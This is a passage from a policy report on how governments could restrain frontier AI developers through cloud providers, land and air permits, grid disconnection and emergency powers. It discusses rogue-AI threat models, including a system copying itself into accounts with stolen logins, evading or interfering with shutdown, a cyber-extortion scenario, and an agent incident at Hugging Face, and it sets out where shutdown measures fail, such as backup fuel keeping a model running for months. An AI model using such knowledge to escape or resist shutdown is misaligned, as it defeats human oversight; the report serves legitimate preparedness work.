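Heim and colleagues found in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could often use information they already had to estimate how much compute a job had used and whether it was training a model or running one. Providers would not need to read the customer's data or code.

| What the provider can measure | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
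| Account and payment details | Who signed the contract and who pays | A shell company can have genuine papers |
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | The customer may also rent elsewhere |
| Electricity use | How hard the chips are working | Training and heavy use of a finished model can look similar |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are sharing one job | Encryption hides the content, and some training methods need less traffic |

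The estimate of compute is simple. If a customer uses *N* chips for *t* seconds, each chip can perform *p* operations a second, and the job achieves a fraction *u* of that speed, the total is

*C* = *N* × *t* × *p* × *u*.

The provider knows from its own records how many chips a customer used, for how long, and their peak speed. It can estimate from power use what share of that speed the chips achieved. Biden's executive order used 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold for large models. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 29 days. The full Abilene site would reach it in less than three days.

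The 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to report a transaction. If the signing of a large contract triggered the report, it could reach officials well before training began. But if providers only had to report once the computing passed 10^26 operations, a site like Abilene might have done about six times that much by the time the report arrived. Officials who wanted advance warning would need providers to report the contract when it was signed.

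Cloud providers also find it harder than before to tell training from ordinary use. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. The model spends most of this time producing answers, as it would for paying users. Even a provider that correctly identified a training run would not normally know whether the model was learning to design medicines or to break into computers.

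Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows how much a cloud provider can miss. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found storage and AI use that supported parts of the report. These records helped Microsoft check the allegation, but it needed the newspaper's reporting to know what to look for.

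### Three customers

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, is a useful test of how identity checks would handle a foreign shell company. Its internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect it to past Chinese state investment through a network of other companies.

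A provider that asked only for owners of 25% or more could miss a backer who held smaller stakes through several companies, or who supplied money and customers without owning shares. Requiring providers to look for "substantial control" is more useful, but someone has to trace who holds that control. The 2024 proposal would not have covered Megaspeed's own cloud business anyway, because it applied to US providers and their foreign resellers. The November rule reaches such a company because suppliers must now check both who owns a foreign data center and whom it serves.

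Even then, officials may disagree about what they have found. Better customer records would not have settled the argument over Megaspeed, for example. The company denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that it might have waited to protect relations with China, Tang reported.

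A large cloud provider knows which leading AI developers rent from it. Amazon, for example, negotiates large deliveries of compute with Anthropic long in advance. But the 2024 proposal would have exempted customers whose beneficial owners were all American, and it would have required reports only on foreign persons' training runs. To cover American developers, a government would need a different rule that required reports on the largest training runs regardless of who the customer was.

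Officials would also have to combine reports from different providers, because Anthropic rents from several clouds and each can measure only the work on its own chips. A provider may be reluctant to report a customer that pays it billions of dollars, or in which it has invested. Amazon did take its concerns about Fable 5 to the White House in June 2026, but its researchers had found the problem by testing the model, which any user could have done.

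**A developer that owns its data centers** has no cloud provider to check it. SpaceXAI can train models on its own chips at Colossus 2, and Google can train models in its own data centers. The 2024 proposal would require Google's cloud business to identify foreign customers, but it wouldn't cover Google's own researchers because they aren't customers. The government would have to demand reports from the developer itself. It could use power consumption and satellite images to check only roughly how much computing the reports left out.

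The proposal covered rented servers even when one customer had a whole machine to itself, but it is less clear whether it would have covered Anthropic's leases of whole racks of Google's chips. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could choose contracts that made it look more like an owner.

### Suspending service

A provider suspends a customer by disabling the customer's logins, stopping its rented machines and blocking their traffic. Other customers in the same data center can keep working, so suspension harms bystanders much less than cutting off the building's electricity. The technical steps can take minutes, but the decision to suspend has usually taken longer.

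Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, late on January 10, 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove violent posts and gave it about a day's notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler returned on February 15 by moving to another host.

On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services on July 22, although neither Indian nor US law required it to. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored service by July 30, before the court ruled.

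Microsoft took four days to cut off Nayara and restored service eight days later. It made both decisions itself, and a lawsuit in a large market gave it a reason to reconsider. To keep a developer offline, a government would need a binding order that prevented the provider from restoring service on its own. Whether US emergency statutes allow such an order is a separate question.

A customer with advance warning can undermine a cutoff by moving its data first. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli unit's services on September 25, 2025, seven weeks after the first *Guardian* report. The unit had reportedly moved its recordings, which the newspaper put at about 8,000 terabytes, within days of that report. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up only 4 terabytes, so a developer could move them much faster.

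None of these customers was a frontier developer, and they mostly lost storage, web hosting or office software. A frontier developer would find it harder than Parler did to replace its provider, because few companies have hundreds of thousands of spare AI chips. But a developer that spreads its work over several clouds, as Anthropic does, could keep running until all of them had suspended it, and even then it could use any chips it controlled directly.

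Suspension would be less useful against an AI system that had copied itself to other people's accounts. Identity checks might stop it from opening new accounts in its own name, but it could use logins stolen from customers who had already passed the checks. Providers would have to look for odd behavior, such as a small accounting firm suddenly renting a thousand chips. A copy that needed only a few chips would be much harder to notice.

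## Can permits for land, air and grid connection restrain a project?

A developer that owns its data centers has no cloud provider to check it, but it needs approval from several public bodies to build them. Those bodies have the most power over a site before construction starts. Once the site is running, they usually have to prove that the owner broke a rule before they can stop operations, and the owner can challenge them in court.

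### The permissions a large site needs

No single office approves a data center in the United States. Local governments decide what owners may build on their land, state agencies control air pollution and much of the water, and utilities connect buildings to the grid under the supervision of state regulators. The times below are rough because they vary by state and depend heavily on local opposition.

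| Permission | Who usually grants it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or other land-use approval | City or county | A few months on land already zoned for industry, a year or more for a contested rezoning |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency, under rules that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved | Months for a small source, up to a year from a complete application for a large one |
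| Water supply, discharge and stormwater | Local utility or state agency, plus the Army Corps of Engineers for work in wetlands | Weeks for a standard stormwater permit, months or years for a large new withdrawal |
| Grid connection | Utility, often with a regional grid operator | One to several years, or longer if the site needs a new transmission line |

The grid connection is often the slowest step. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and some take more than twenty, according to the last part of *Compute in America*, a 2025 series by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Developers build the biggest AI sites much faster, so they have a strong reason to generate their own power. IFP describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data center. When they learned that the power company would first need to do a long study, they decided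 to build their own supply.

AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. By IFP's figures, a year's power for an H100 chip costs about 5% of the annualized capital cost of the chip and its data center. Paying double for electricity would raise the total by only about 5%. But a developer that burns gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection needs an air permit for the turbines.

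### Before and after construction

An agency can hold up a proposed site by not approving it, and delay is expensive for the developer. Spreading the $31.2 billion cost of OpenAI's Abilene site over four years, as IFP does in its own estimate, gives a loss of about $650 million for each month a finished site of that size sits idle. A developer facing such a loss will concede a lot to get a permit on time. It may also be tempted to start without one, because the maximum federal penalty for breaking the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation, or less than $4 million a month.

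After construction, the agency must justify stopping the site. Federal rules let a state reopen a large polluter's operating permit only for specific causes, such as a material mistake, and normally require 30 days' notice. State laws generally give the permit holder a hearing and an appeal, and a court can suspend the agency's decision in the meantime. In most states, an owner who has built in reliance on a valid zoning approval gains a right to keep using the building if the city later changes its rules. Fear of a dangerous AI model is not a ground for withdrawing any of these permits.

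Even if an agency withdrew a permit, the computers might keep running. An air permit covers the generators, so a site with a large enough grid connection could switch them off and run on grid power. A data center that cools its chips by evaporation would have to stop if it lost its water supply, but one that recirculates the same water needs little new water. The power to disconnect a running site from the grid is separate from the power to refuse it a connection. Texas now requires shutoff equipment at large new sites so that they can be disconnected.

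### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, twice ran gas turbines for its data centers without air permits. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in federal court, gives the plaintiffs' account. An xAI subsidiary leased a site in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2024 for a data center called Colossus 1. By August, 16 turbines were powering it, and by the end of March 2025 the site had 35, with a total capacity of 421 MW. Residents objected at public meetings and in hundreds of letters. In July 2025, nearly a year after the first turbines started running, the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them.

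That same month, xAI asked Mississippi's environmental regulator about turbines for its next data center, Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but the turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines were exempt from permits if they stayed on their trailers and left within twelve months. The first three arrived on August 1. By early January 2026 there were 27, with a capacity of 495 MW, about 40% of the IT power that Epoch AI now estimates for Colossus 2.

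A thermal image that campaigners took from the air on October 31, 2025, showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running. Early in 2026 the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, reports in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that drone footage taken nearly two weeks after the ruling showed some still operating.

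Meanwhile, xAI had applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling 1,200 MW. The state's permit board approved it on March 10, 2026, the Mississippi Free Press reported, at most about seven months after the company applied. The vote was unanimous, although hundreds of people had denounced the project at a hearing in February, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the vote came a week after an xAI official discussed the site at the White House. The permit covered none of the 27 turbines already there.

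The NAACP and two other groups appealed the new permit on April 9 (NAACP (2026)). On April 14, the NAACP sued over the 27 turbines, 60 days after giving the notice that the Clean Air Act requires for most such claims. In May, it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued (NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)).

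In June the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's AI chief all asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. The Justice Department called the data center "a matter of paramount national security," Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. By June, court filings counted 57 turbines, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By October there were 69, and Mississippi had let some of them stay five months past the twelve-month limit because the permanent turbines were late.

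Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the Justice Department could join the case but not end it. An appeals court had just refused to pause the proceedings, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's letter to xAI did not bind the court, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). Earthjustice's list of developments up to that day includes no order to stop the turbines.

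The case got past the motions to dismiss almost 15 months after the first turbines arrived. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the record for computing capacity at a single site more than quadruples in that time. Fines are also unlikely to change a developer's mind. If the judge counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX about $41 million a day for computing capacity. An injunction would be a much greater threat, at least until the permanent turbines are ready.

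But the regulator in Southaven supported the developer. A state that wanted to stop xAI could have refused the exemption in the same four days, and the company would have had to wait or openly defy it. The case is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can do when a state supports a project than of what a state could do to stop one. It also shows that while officials might offer a developer easier permitting in return for safety commitments, they cannot promise that its neighbors won't sue.

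### States that pause construction and a federal government that speeds it up

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new large data centers, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the grid, according to Scripps News' *New York puts yearlong moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Some cities had already adopted similar measures, including St. Charles, Missouri, which began a one-year pause in August 2025.

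A moratorium avoids some of the difficulties of withdrawing a permit. Hochul did not have to show that any company had done wrong, and one order covered the whole state. But a moratorium applies only to new construction, and a developer can build in another state. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted projects at about a third of what Abilene cost. Several of the states with plenty of land and power would have to act together to slow a frontier developer much.

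The federal government has instead been using its control over land and permits to speed up data center construction. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centers, with some security requirements for the companies that used it. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer federal sites for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own properties for data centers, including land at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at the Idaho National Laboratory.

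Building on federal land frees a developer from much local control, but a private company there still needs an air permit, usually from the state. The president also cannot cancel a state moratorium alone. When Trump asked in December 2025 for legislation to override many state AI laws, the request left out state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Congress could still override such state laws.

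### Conditions that last after construction

Before construction, officials could secure powers to use later, because the owner would agree to conditions to get approval. A permit or connection agreement might require the owner to name its main customers, admit inspectors, test a shutdown procedure every year, and switch off the computers if a named official ordered it. If the owner later refused to comply, officials would have grounds to withdraw the permit or ask a court to enforce the condition.

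Some existing rules work in a similar way. Operating permits for large sources of air pollution must already let inspectors enter the site. Singapore makes companies compete for permission to build new data center capacity and favors efficient, low-carbon projects. Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining. It can charge a customer additional connection costs if it finds within five years that the customer is mining after applying for another use. This is the closest precedent for AI because the terms depend on what the computers are calculating. But unlike a mining operation, which usually does only one thing, a large data center may switch between training and ordinary cloud work from one day to the next.

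IFP proposed a broader bargain in 2025. The government would help companies build AI sites of at least 5 gigawatts in "Special Compute Zones," with faster permits and help financing power plants. In return, the companies would commit to much stronger security. IFP mainly wanted to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models, but the same bargain could include inspections and a shutdown procedure. On federal land the government would also be the landlord, so it could write these terms into the lease and end the lease if the company broke them.

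Without a new law, many of these conditions would be open to legal challenge because they have little to do with the permit's purpose. An air agency has only the powers the legislature gave it, so a court would probably strike down a condition that let it stop AI training. The Constitution also limits what officials can demand in exchange for a land-use permit. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a condition requiring an owner to give up property rights must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause, and roughly proportional to it. A shutoff switch that protects the grid could pass that test easily. A right to inspect AI models would be much harder to defend unless a legislature had made AI safety one of the permit's purposes.

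Strict conditions might also drive developers elsewhere. Training can take place far from a model's users, so a company can choose its site for power and friendly officials. A federal law would stop US states from undercutting one another, but it wouldn't bind the Gulf states, which IFP says are trying to attract AI companies with cheap energy and large investment funds. A developer that moved there would be subject to US export controls, so Washington could use chip licenses to support its conditions at home if it wanted to restrain the developer, though in Southaven it took the developer's side.

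Conditions would also come too late for sites that already have their permits. The first sites subject to them might not open until almost two years after officials adopted the policy, and the developer could keep using its older sites without accepting the new terms.

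## Can officials cut a data center's electricity, and would the computers stop?

A utility can disconnect a data center in minutes, using the same equipment that isolates a damaged power line. But US rules mostly let it cut off a customer when the grid is short of power, the bill is unpaid or the wiring is unsafe. None clearly covers a site that is dangerous because of the AI system running there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. Even if they could, batteries and generators would keep the computers at most large data centers running for a while.

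### Who can disconnect a site

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines that end at one or more substations, where transformers lower the voltage. The utility can cut the connection by opening circuit breakers at the substation, usually from a distant control room. A large campus may have several feeds, all of which the utility would have to disconnect. The data center's operator has its own breakers inside the site. A regional grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic states or ERCOT in Texas, balances supply and demand over a wide area. It owns no lines, so it relies on utilities to carry out its instructions.

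Utilities have disconnected far more power than any AI site uses. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT ordered them to cut off customers, a step called firm load shed, to keep the Texas grid from collapsing. At the worst point they had disconnected about 20,000 MW, more than 16 times what OpenAI's Abilene campus is planned to draw. The storm killed more than 200 people, and politicians have since become much more in favor of disconnecting data centers before homes.

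A utility needs a legal ground to cut off a particular customer. Its terms of service, which state regulators approve, usually let it disconnect someone who hasn't paid, after giving notice, or someone whose electrical equipment is dangerous, often without notice. A governor could argue that a dangerous AI system makes the premises dangerous too, but regulators wrote those rules with fires and electric shocks in mind. A utility that accepted the argument could face an enormous claim for damages if a court later rejected it, so its lawyers would want a court order or a clear emergency order first.

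### Section 202(c) and the orders of 2026

The main federal emergency power over electricity supply is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It covers emergencies that result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, lines or fuel, or "other causes." The Secretary of Energy can then order whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency, without prior notice or a hearing.

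The government used this power on data centers several times in 2026. During Winter Storm Fern in January, it let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites in Texas, and the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* gave PJM similar authority. PJM's grid covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

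PJM asked for the same authority on May 17, during a heat wave, when it expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. The Department of Energy granted it on May 18 in *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which expired at the end of May 20. PJM could use the authority only as a last resort before shedding firm load, or once load shedding had begun. The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, military sites, emergency call centers and water treatment plants.

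PJM obtained another order for the heat of early July. On July 3 it asked for an extension, and the Department of Energy granted it the same day in *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). According to the extension, conditions on the evening of July 2 had "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the backup generators.

The government can evidently act on electricity within a day, but in this case it had several advantages. Weather forecasts gave the grid operator, PJM, several days' warning, and PJM, the utilities and the department all agreed on what was wrong. The Energy Secretary had also written to grid operators about backup generators in January, so by May everybody had a recent order to copy. Officials facing a runaway project would probably have none of these advantages.

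The orders were also meant to keep homes on the grid by moving data centers to backup power, not to shut the data centers down. A data center that fully complied would have kept training its models using diesel or gas generators. The Department of Energy wanted to put the country's unused backup generation to work, and estimated it at "tens of gigawatts."

If a secretary used section 202(c) to stop an AI system by cutting a data center's power on a mild day, with plenty of electricity available, the order would be easy to attack in court. Every cause that the statute names is a problem with the supply of electricity, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list, here "other causes," as covering only more of the same kind. The department's regulations also define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity. The secretary's best argument would rest on the words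 "other causes" and on the idea that a power to order deliveries of electricity includes a power to send it somewhere else. The order would be easier to defend if the AI system were disrupting power plants, since officials could then point to a real threat to supply. Other emergency statutes might fit better.

### Texas requires shutoff equipment

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, partly because of the 2021 storm. It applies to customers that draw 75 MW or more and connect to the grid after December 31, 2025. Before such a customer connects, equipment must be in place that lets the utility cut its power during firm load shed. Earlier in a grid emergency, ERCOT can have the utility tell these customers to reduce their use or switch to backup generators.

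Because of Senate Bill 6, the equipment for cutting a data center's power has already been installed and tested, and someone has worked out who gives the instruction. That would save time in an AI emergency, but the law authorizes using the equipment only when the grid is short of power. The legislature could add another ground, such as an order from the governor after a finding that an AI system was out of control, and sites could use the equipment they already had.

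The law also misses some important sites. The first buildings at Abilene were running by September 2025, so at least part of that campus probably falls outside the requirement. OpenAI's planned off-grid campus in Shackelford County would have no utility connection to cut. A site that does lose its grid supply under Senate Bill 6 may keep computing on its own generators. Texas lawmakers had no reason to prevent this, because their aim was to get the electricity back.

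### Federal regulators reject a plan to cut off data centers first

Other states may find this harder to arrange. The Texas grid barely crosses the state's borders, so it is mostly outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission. FERC does have authority over PJM's grid, while the 13 states it covers regulate retail sales.

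PJM is running short of power. Its July 2026 auction for supplies in 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs, more than five times the planned demand at Abilene. In August it proposed that new data centers of 50 MW or more be the first to lose power in a shortage unless they brought new generation. The rule would have started on June 1, 2027.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It objected that the rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed," which is for the states to decide (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). It also thought the plan appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept two small parts, the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of the customers that meet it. PJM may file a new version.

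The decision concerned shortages, so it would not have directly affected a runaway project even if PJM had won, but it shows how carefully federal regulators treat the choice of which customer to disconnect. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) summarized the result as leaving the question largely to the states. If a dangerous system were running at sites in Virginia, Ohio and Indiana, officials relying on ordinary utility rules might need the cooperation of three state governments. They could still use the registry's current list of every new customer above 50 MW to find out which utility to call, although the list would not show which AI systems were running at each site.

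Customers can also agree to be cut off. PJM now has services for data centers that stand next to a power plant and share its grid connection, under which they accept limits on what they draw in certain conditions, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026). A developer in a hurry may accept such limits to avoid waiting for new transmission lines. Other grid operators have filed rules on flexible demand, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If FERC approves these rules, more data centers will be able to reduce their use on request. However, the limits in these arrangements are tied to grid conditions, and a utility that invoked them for another reason would be breaking its contract.

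### What happened when Virginia's data centers left the grid

In 2026, more than 3 gigawatts (GW) of data center demand in Virginia disappeared from the grid within seconds, without any official ordering it (Owens, 2026, *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*). That is as much power as two and a half Abilene campuses would draw.

A smaller event in the same state shows how this can happen. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage drops in under 90 seconds. Data centers protect their computers with an uninterruptible power supply, batteries that take over immediately when the voltage drops. Many of these systems count disturbances, and after three within a minute they stay on backup power until someone resets them. About 60 data centers switched to backup power, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 MW. Staff had to reconnect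 many of the sites by hand, which took hours.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. From the grid's side, the data centers seemed to have shut down, but batteries briefly powered the computers until the generators started. A utility that opened its breakers to stop an AI system would trigger the same sequence, because the backup equipment responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause.

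Losing so much demand at once can also damage the grid. Power plants keep producing for a moment, so frequency and voltage rise, and other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. ERCOT's planners estimate that the Texas grid can safely absorb a sudden loss of demand of up to about 2,600 MW. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has issued its highest level of alert and required action on data centers that drop off suddenly, according to headlines collected in Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency*. Officials who wanted to disconnect several frontier sites together would therefore need the grid operator's help to do it in stages or to turn down power plants at the same time. That should take minutes or hours, but the operator would have to know about the plan in advance.

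### How long backup power lasts

Backup batteries usually last several minutes. Diesel generators can run as long as they have fuel, and large data centers commonly store enough for one or two days at full power, with contracts for more deliveries. Some newer AI sites have backup for only part of their load, so a power cut would stop much of their computing immediately. Developers do not always think it worth buying generators for every chip, because a training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after an outage.

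Stored fuel lasts longer if the site uses less power. If the tanks hold enough for *H* hours at full power and the operator cuts consumption to a fraction *x* of full power, the fuel lasts about *H*/*x* hours. For example, a 100 MW data center might have 48 hours of fuel. Diesel generators burn about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, and a road tanker carries about 7,500 gallons.

| Power in use | How long the stored fuel lasts | Deliveries needed to continue after that |
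|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 days | 22 tankers a day |
| 50 MW | 4 days | 11 tankers a day |
| 10 MW | 20 days | 2 tankers a day |
| 1 MW | 200 days | 1 tanker every four or five days |

These figures are rough and hold only if staff can turn off the generators they don't need and move fuel between tanks. One megawatt is enough for about 700 H100 chips, including their cooling. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters fill the memory of about 50 H100s, so 700 chips could run roughly ten copies. A power cut would therefore end a large training run within days, but a determined operator could keep a finished model running for months.

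A growing number of sites routinely generate their own power rather than using on-site generation as a backup. The number of SpaceXAI turbines in Southaven, for example, rose from three to 69 in little over a year. At Abilene, the gas plant could keep about 250,000 H100-equivalents running if it can operate without the grid and its power is shared evenly among all the buildings. These plants burn gas from a pipeline, so they don't depend on fuel stored on site. Developers build them mainly because a grid connection takes years, so connection delays are making grid disconnection a weaker tool.

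### Electricity as the last of six responses

A report by Colgan, Robert Trager and others places grid disconnection last in a sequence of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, because it is the least precise and the most expensive. Colgan is a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, and Trager works on AI governance at Oxford.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it may fail |
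|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the system | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | The list of logins is incomplete |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
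| Force network companies to cut the facility off | Internet carriers, exchanges and building owners | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system is using computers abroad |

The reason to prepare the last response is that the earlier ones could all fail. A developer might be unable to act or might refuse for commercial or legal reasons, or officials might not agree in time that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues assume that the system cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, and warn that a capable one might evade or interfere with a shutdown.

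The report's main scenario is deliberately modest because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a much worse emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for computers. The original developer has no control over the adapted system. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments.

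The report identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail. For example, officials may not know where the system is, or backup power could keep it running. The sites that could run a finished model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than a campus like Abilene. The report also stresses legal and institutional uncertainties, since officials would have to settle during the emergency which of them could give the order and whether a utility had to obey it. According to the report, if companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, with grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop."

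The scenario supports the report's conclusion about electricity more than it shows a need to cut the power. The colocation company has no stake in the AI system and would probably switch off one tenant's machines once investigators showed it the evidence. Disconnecting the building would also shut down every other tenant, or at least force them onto generators. Since the damage builds up over weeks, there may be time to get a court order. Cutting the power would matter more if the developer ran the data center itself and refused to stop, but a developer with its own site is also the most likely to have its own power plant.

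Developers are meanwhile working on the earlier responses. Advanced systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and is aiming for fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases. Automatic shutdown, if it works, will be faster than anything a utility can do, but it requires the developer to control the computers and want to stop.

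### Blocking the fuel and ordering the operator to comply

The objection to Colgan and colleagues that backup power only delays a shutdown is partly right. Police can stop fuel trucks, a pipeline company can close a valve, and a government can order the operator to turn off its generators. How far the objection holds depends on the kind of site.

A blockade would work well against a large diesel-powered site that tried to run as normal, but poorly against one that kept only a small part running. Normal operation would take twenty-two tankers a day, which are impossible to hide, and even a site with full tanks would have to cut back within two days. That is a long time if the system is doing harm over the internet, so officials would also want to cut the network connections.

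Data centers with their own gas plants may be easier to stop than they seem, because they usually store little or no gas. Closing the valve on the supply line would stop the turbines quickly unless they could switch to another fuel. The pipeline company would need legal grounds to do this, just as a utility would to cut off electricity. At Colossus 2, officials would have to cut off both the gas for the turbines in Mississippi and the grid power in Tennessee.

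Ordering the operator to comply is simpler. Its staff can shut down the servers, stop the generators and disconnect the batteries. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for firefighters, which cuts the equipment off from the grid and the batteries at once. But an operator willing to do this could switch off the AI system without cutting anyone else's power, and officials wouldn't need the utility. If the operator refuses, the utility can only pressure it, unless officials also block fuel deliveries to the generators or enter the site.

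Cutting the power may still put useful pressure on the developer. An operator without grid power can run only until its fuel runs out, and its employees and fuel suppliers would each have to decide whether to help it defy the government. Some probably wouldn't. Losing most of its computing would also cost the developer a great deal of money, even if a few hundred chips stayed on.

*there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends energy controls as one safeguard among several. Chip controls can fail through smuggling, and a developer's own safety rules can fail under competitive pressure. Energy controls fail for partly different reasons, such as off-grid generation, so a power cutoff is worth preparing even if it would often fail. The argument is weaker if the main obstacle is that officials can't agree whether a system is dangerous,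 because that disagreement would delay every other response too.

Preparing for a shutoff would not have to be expensive. A state could require the shutoff plan for a large site to cover its generators and gas supply as well as the grid, name the official who can order a shutdown, and have the operator rehearse it once a year. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A remote control that could turn off every generator at a gigawatt site would be a tempting target for hackers. It would be safer to have two people on site operate the switch by hand, provided that someone could be sure of reaching them.

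## Which existing US emergency powers could reach a developer?

The federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c), is much better suited to a power shortage than to a dangerous AI system. Other laws let the president direct companies more broadly, and the Justice Department can ask a judge for an order. But Congress passed these laws for other purposes, and the best known of them mainly lets officials make companies supply things, when stopping a runaway project would require a power to make a company stop.

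| Power | What triggers it | Who must obey | Penalty | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president decides that an order would promote the national defense | Companies able to fill the order, including chip owners and cloud providers | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine | Arguably, by allocating chips or facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Yes, if the foreign connection is real |
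| Section 706 of the Communications Act | War or the threat of war for wired networks, any national emergency for radio | Owners of communications equipment | Up to a year in prison, or 20 years with intent to harm the United States | Yes, but mainly for network links |
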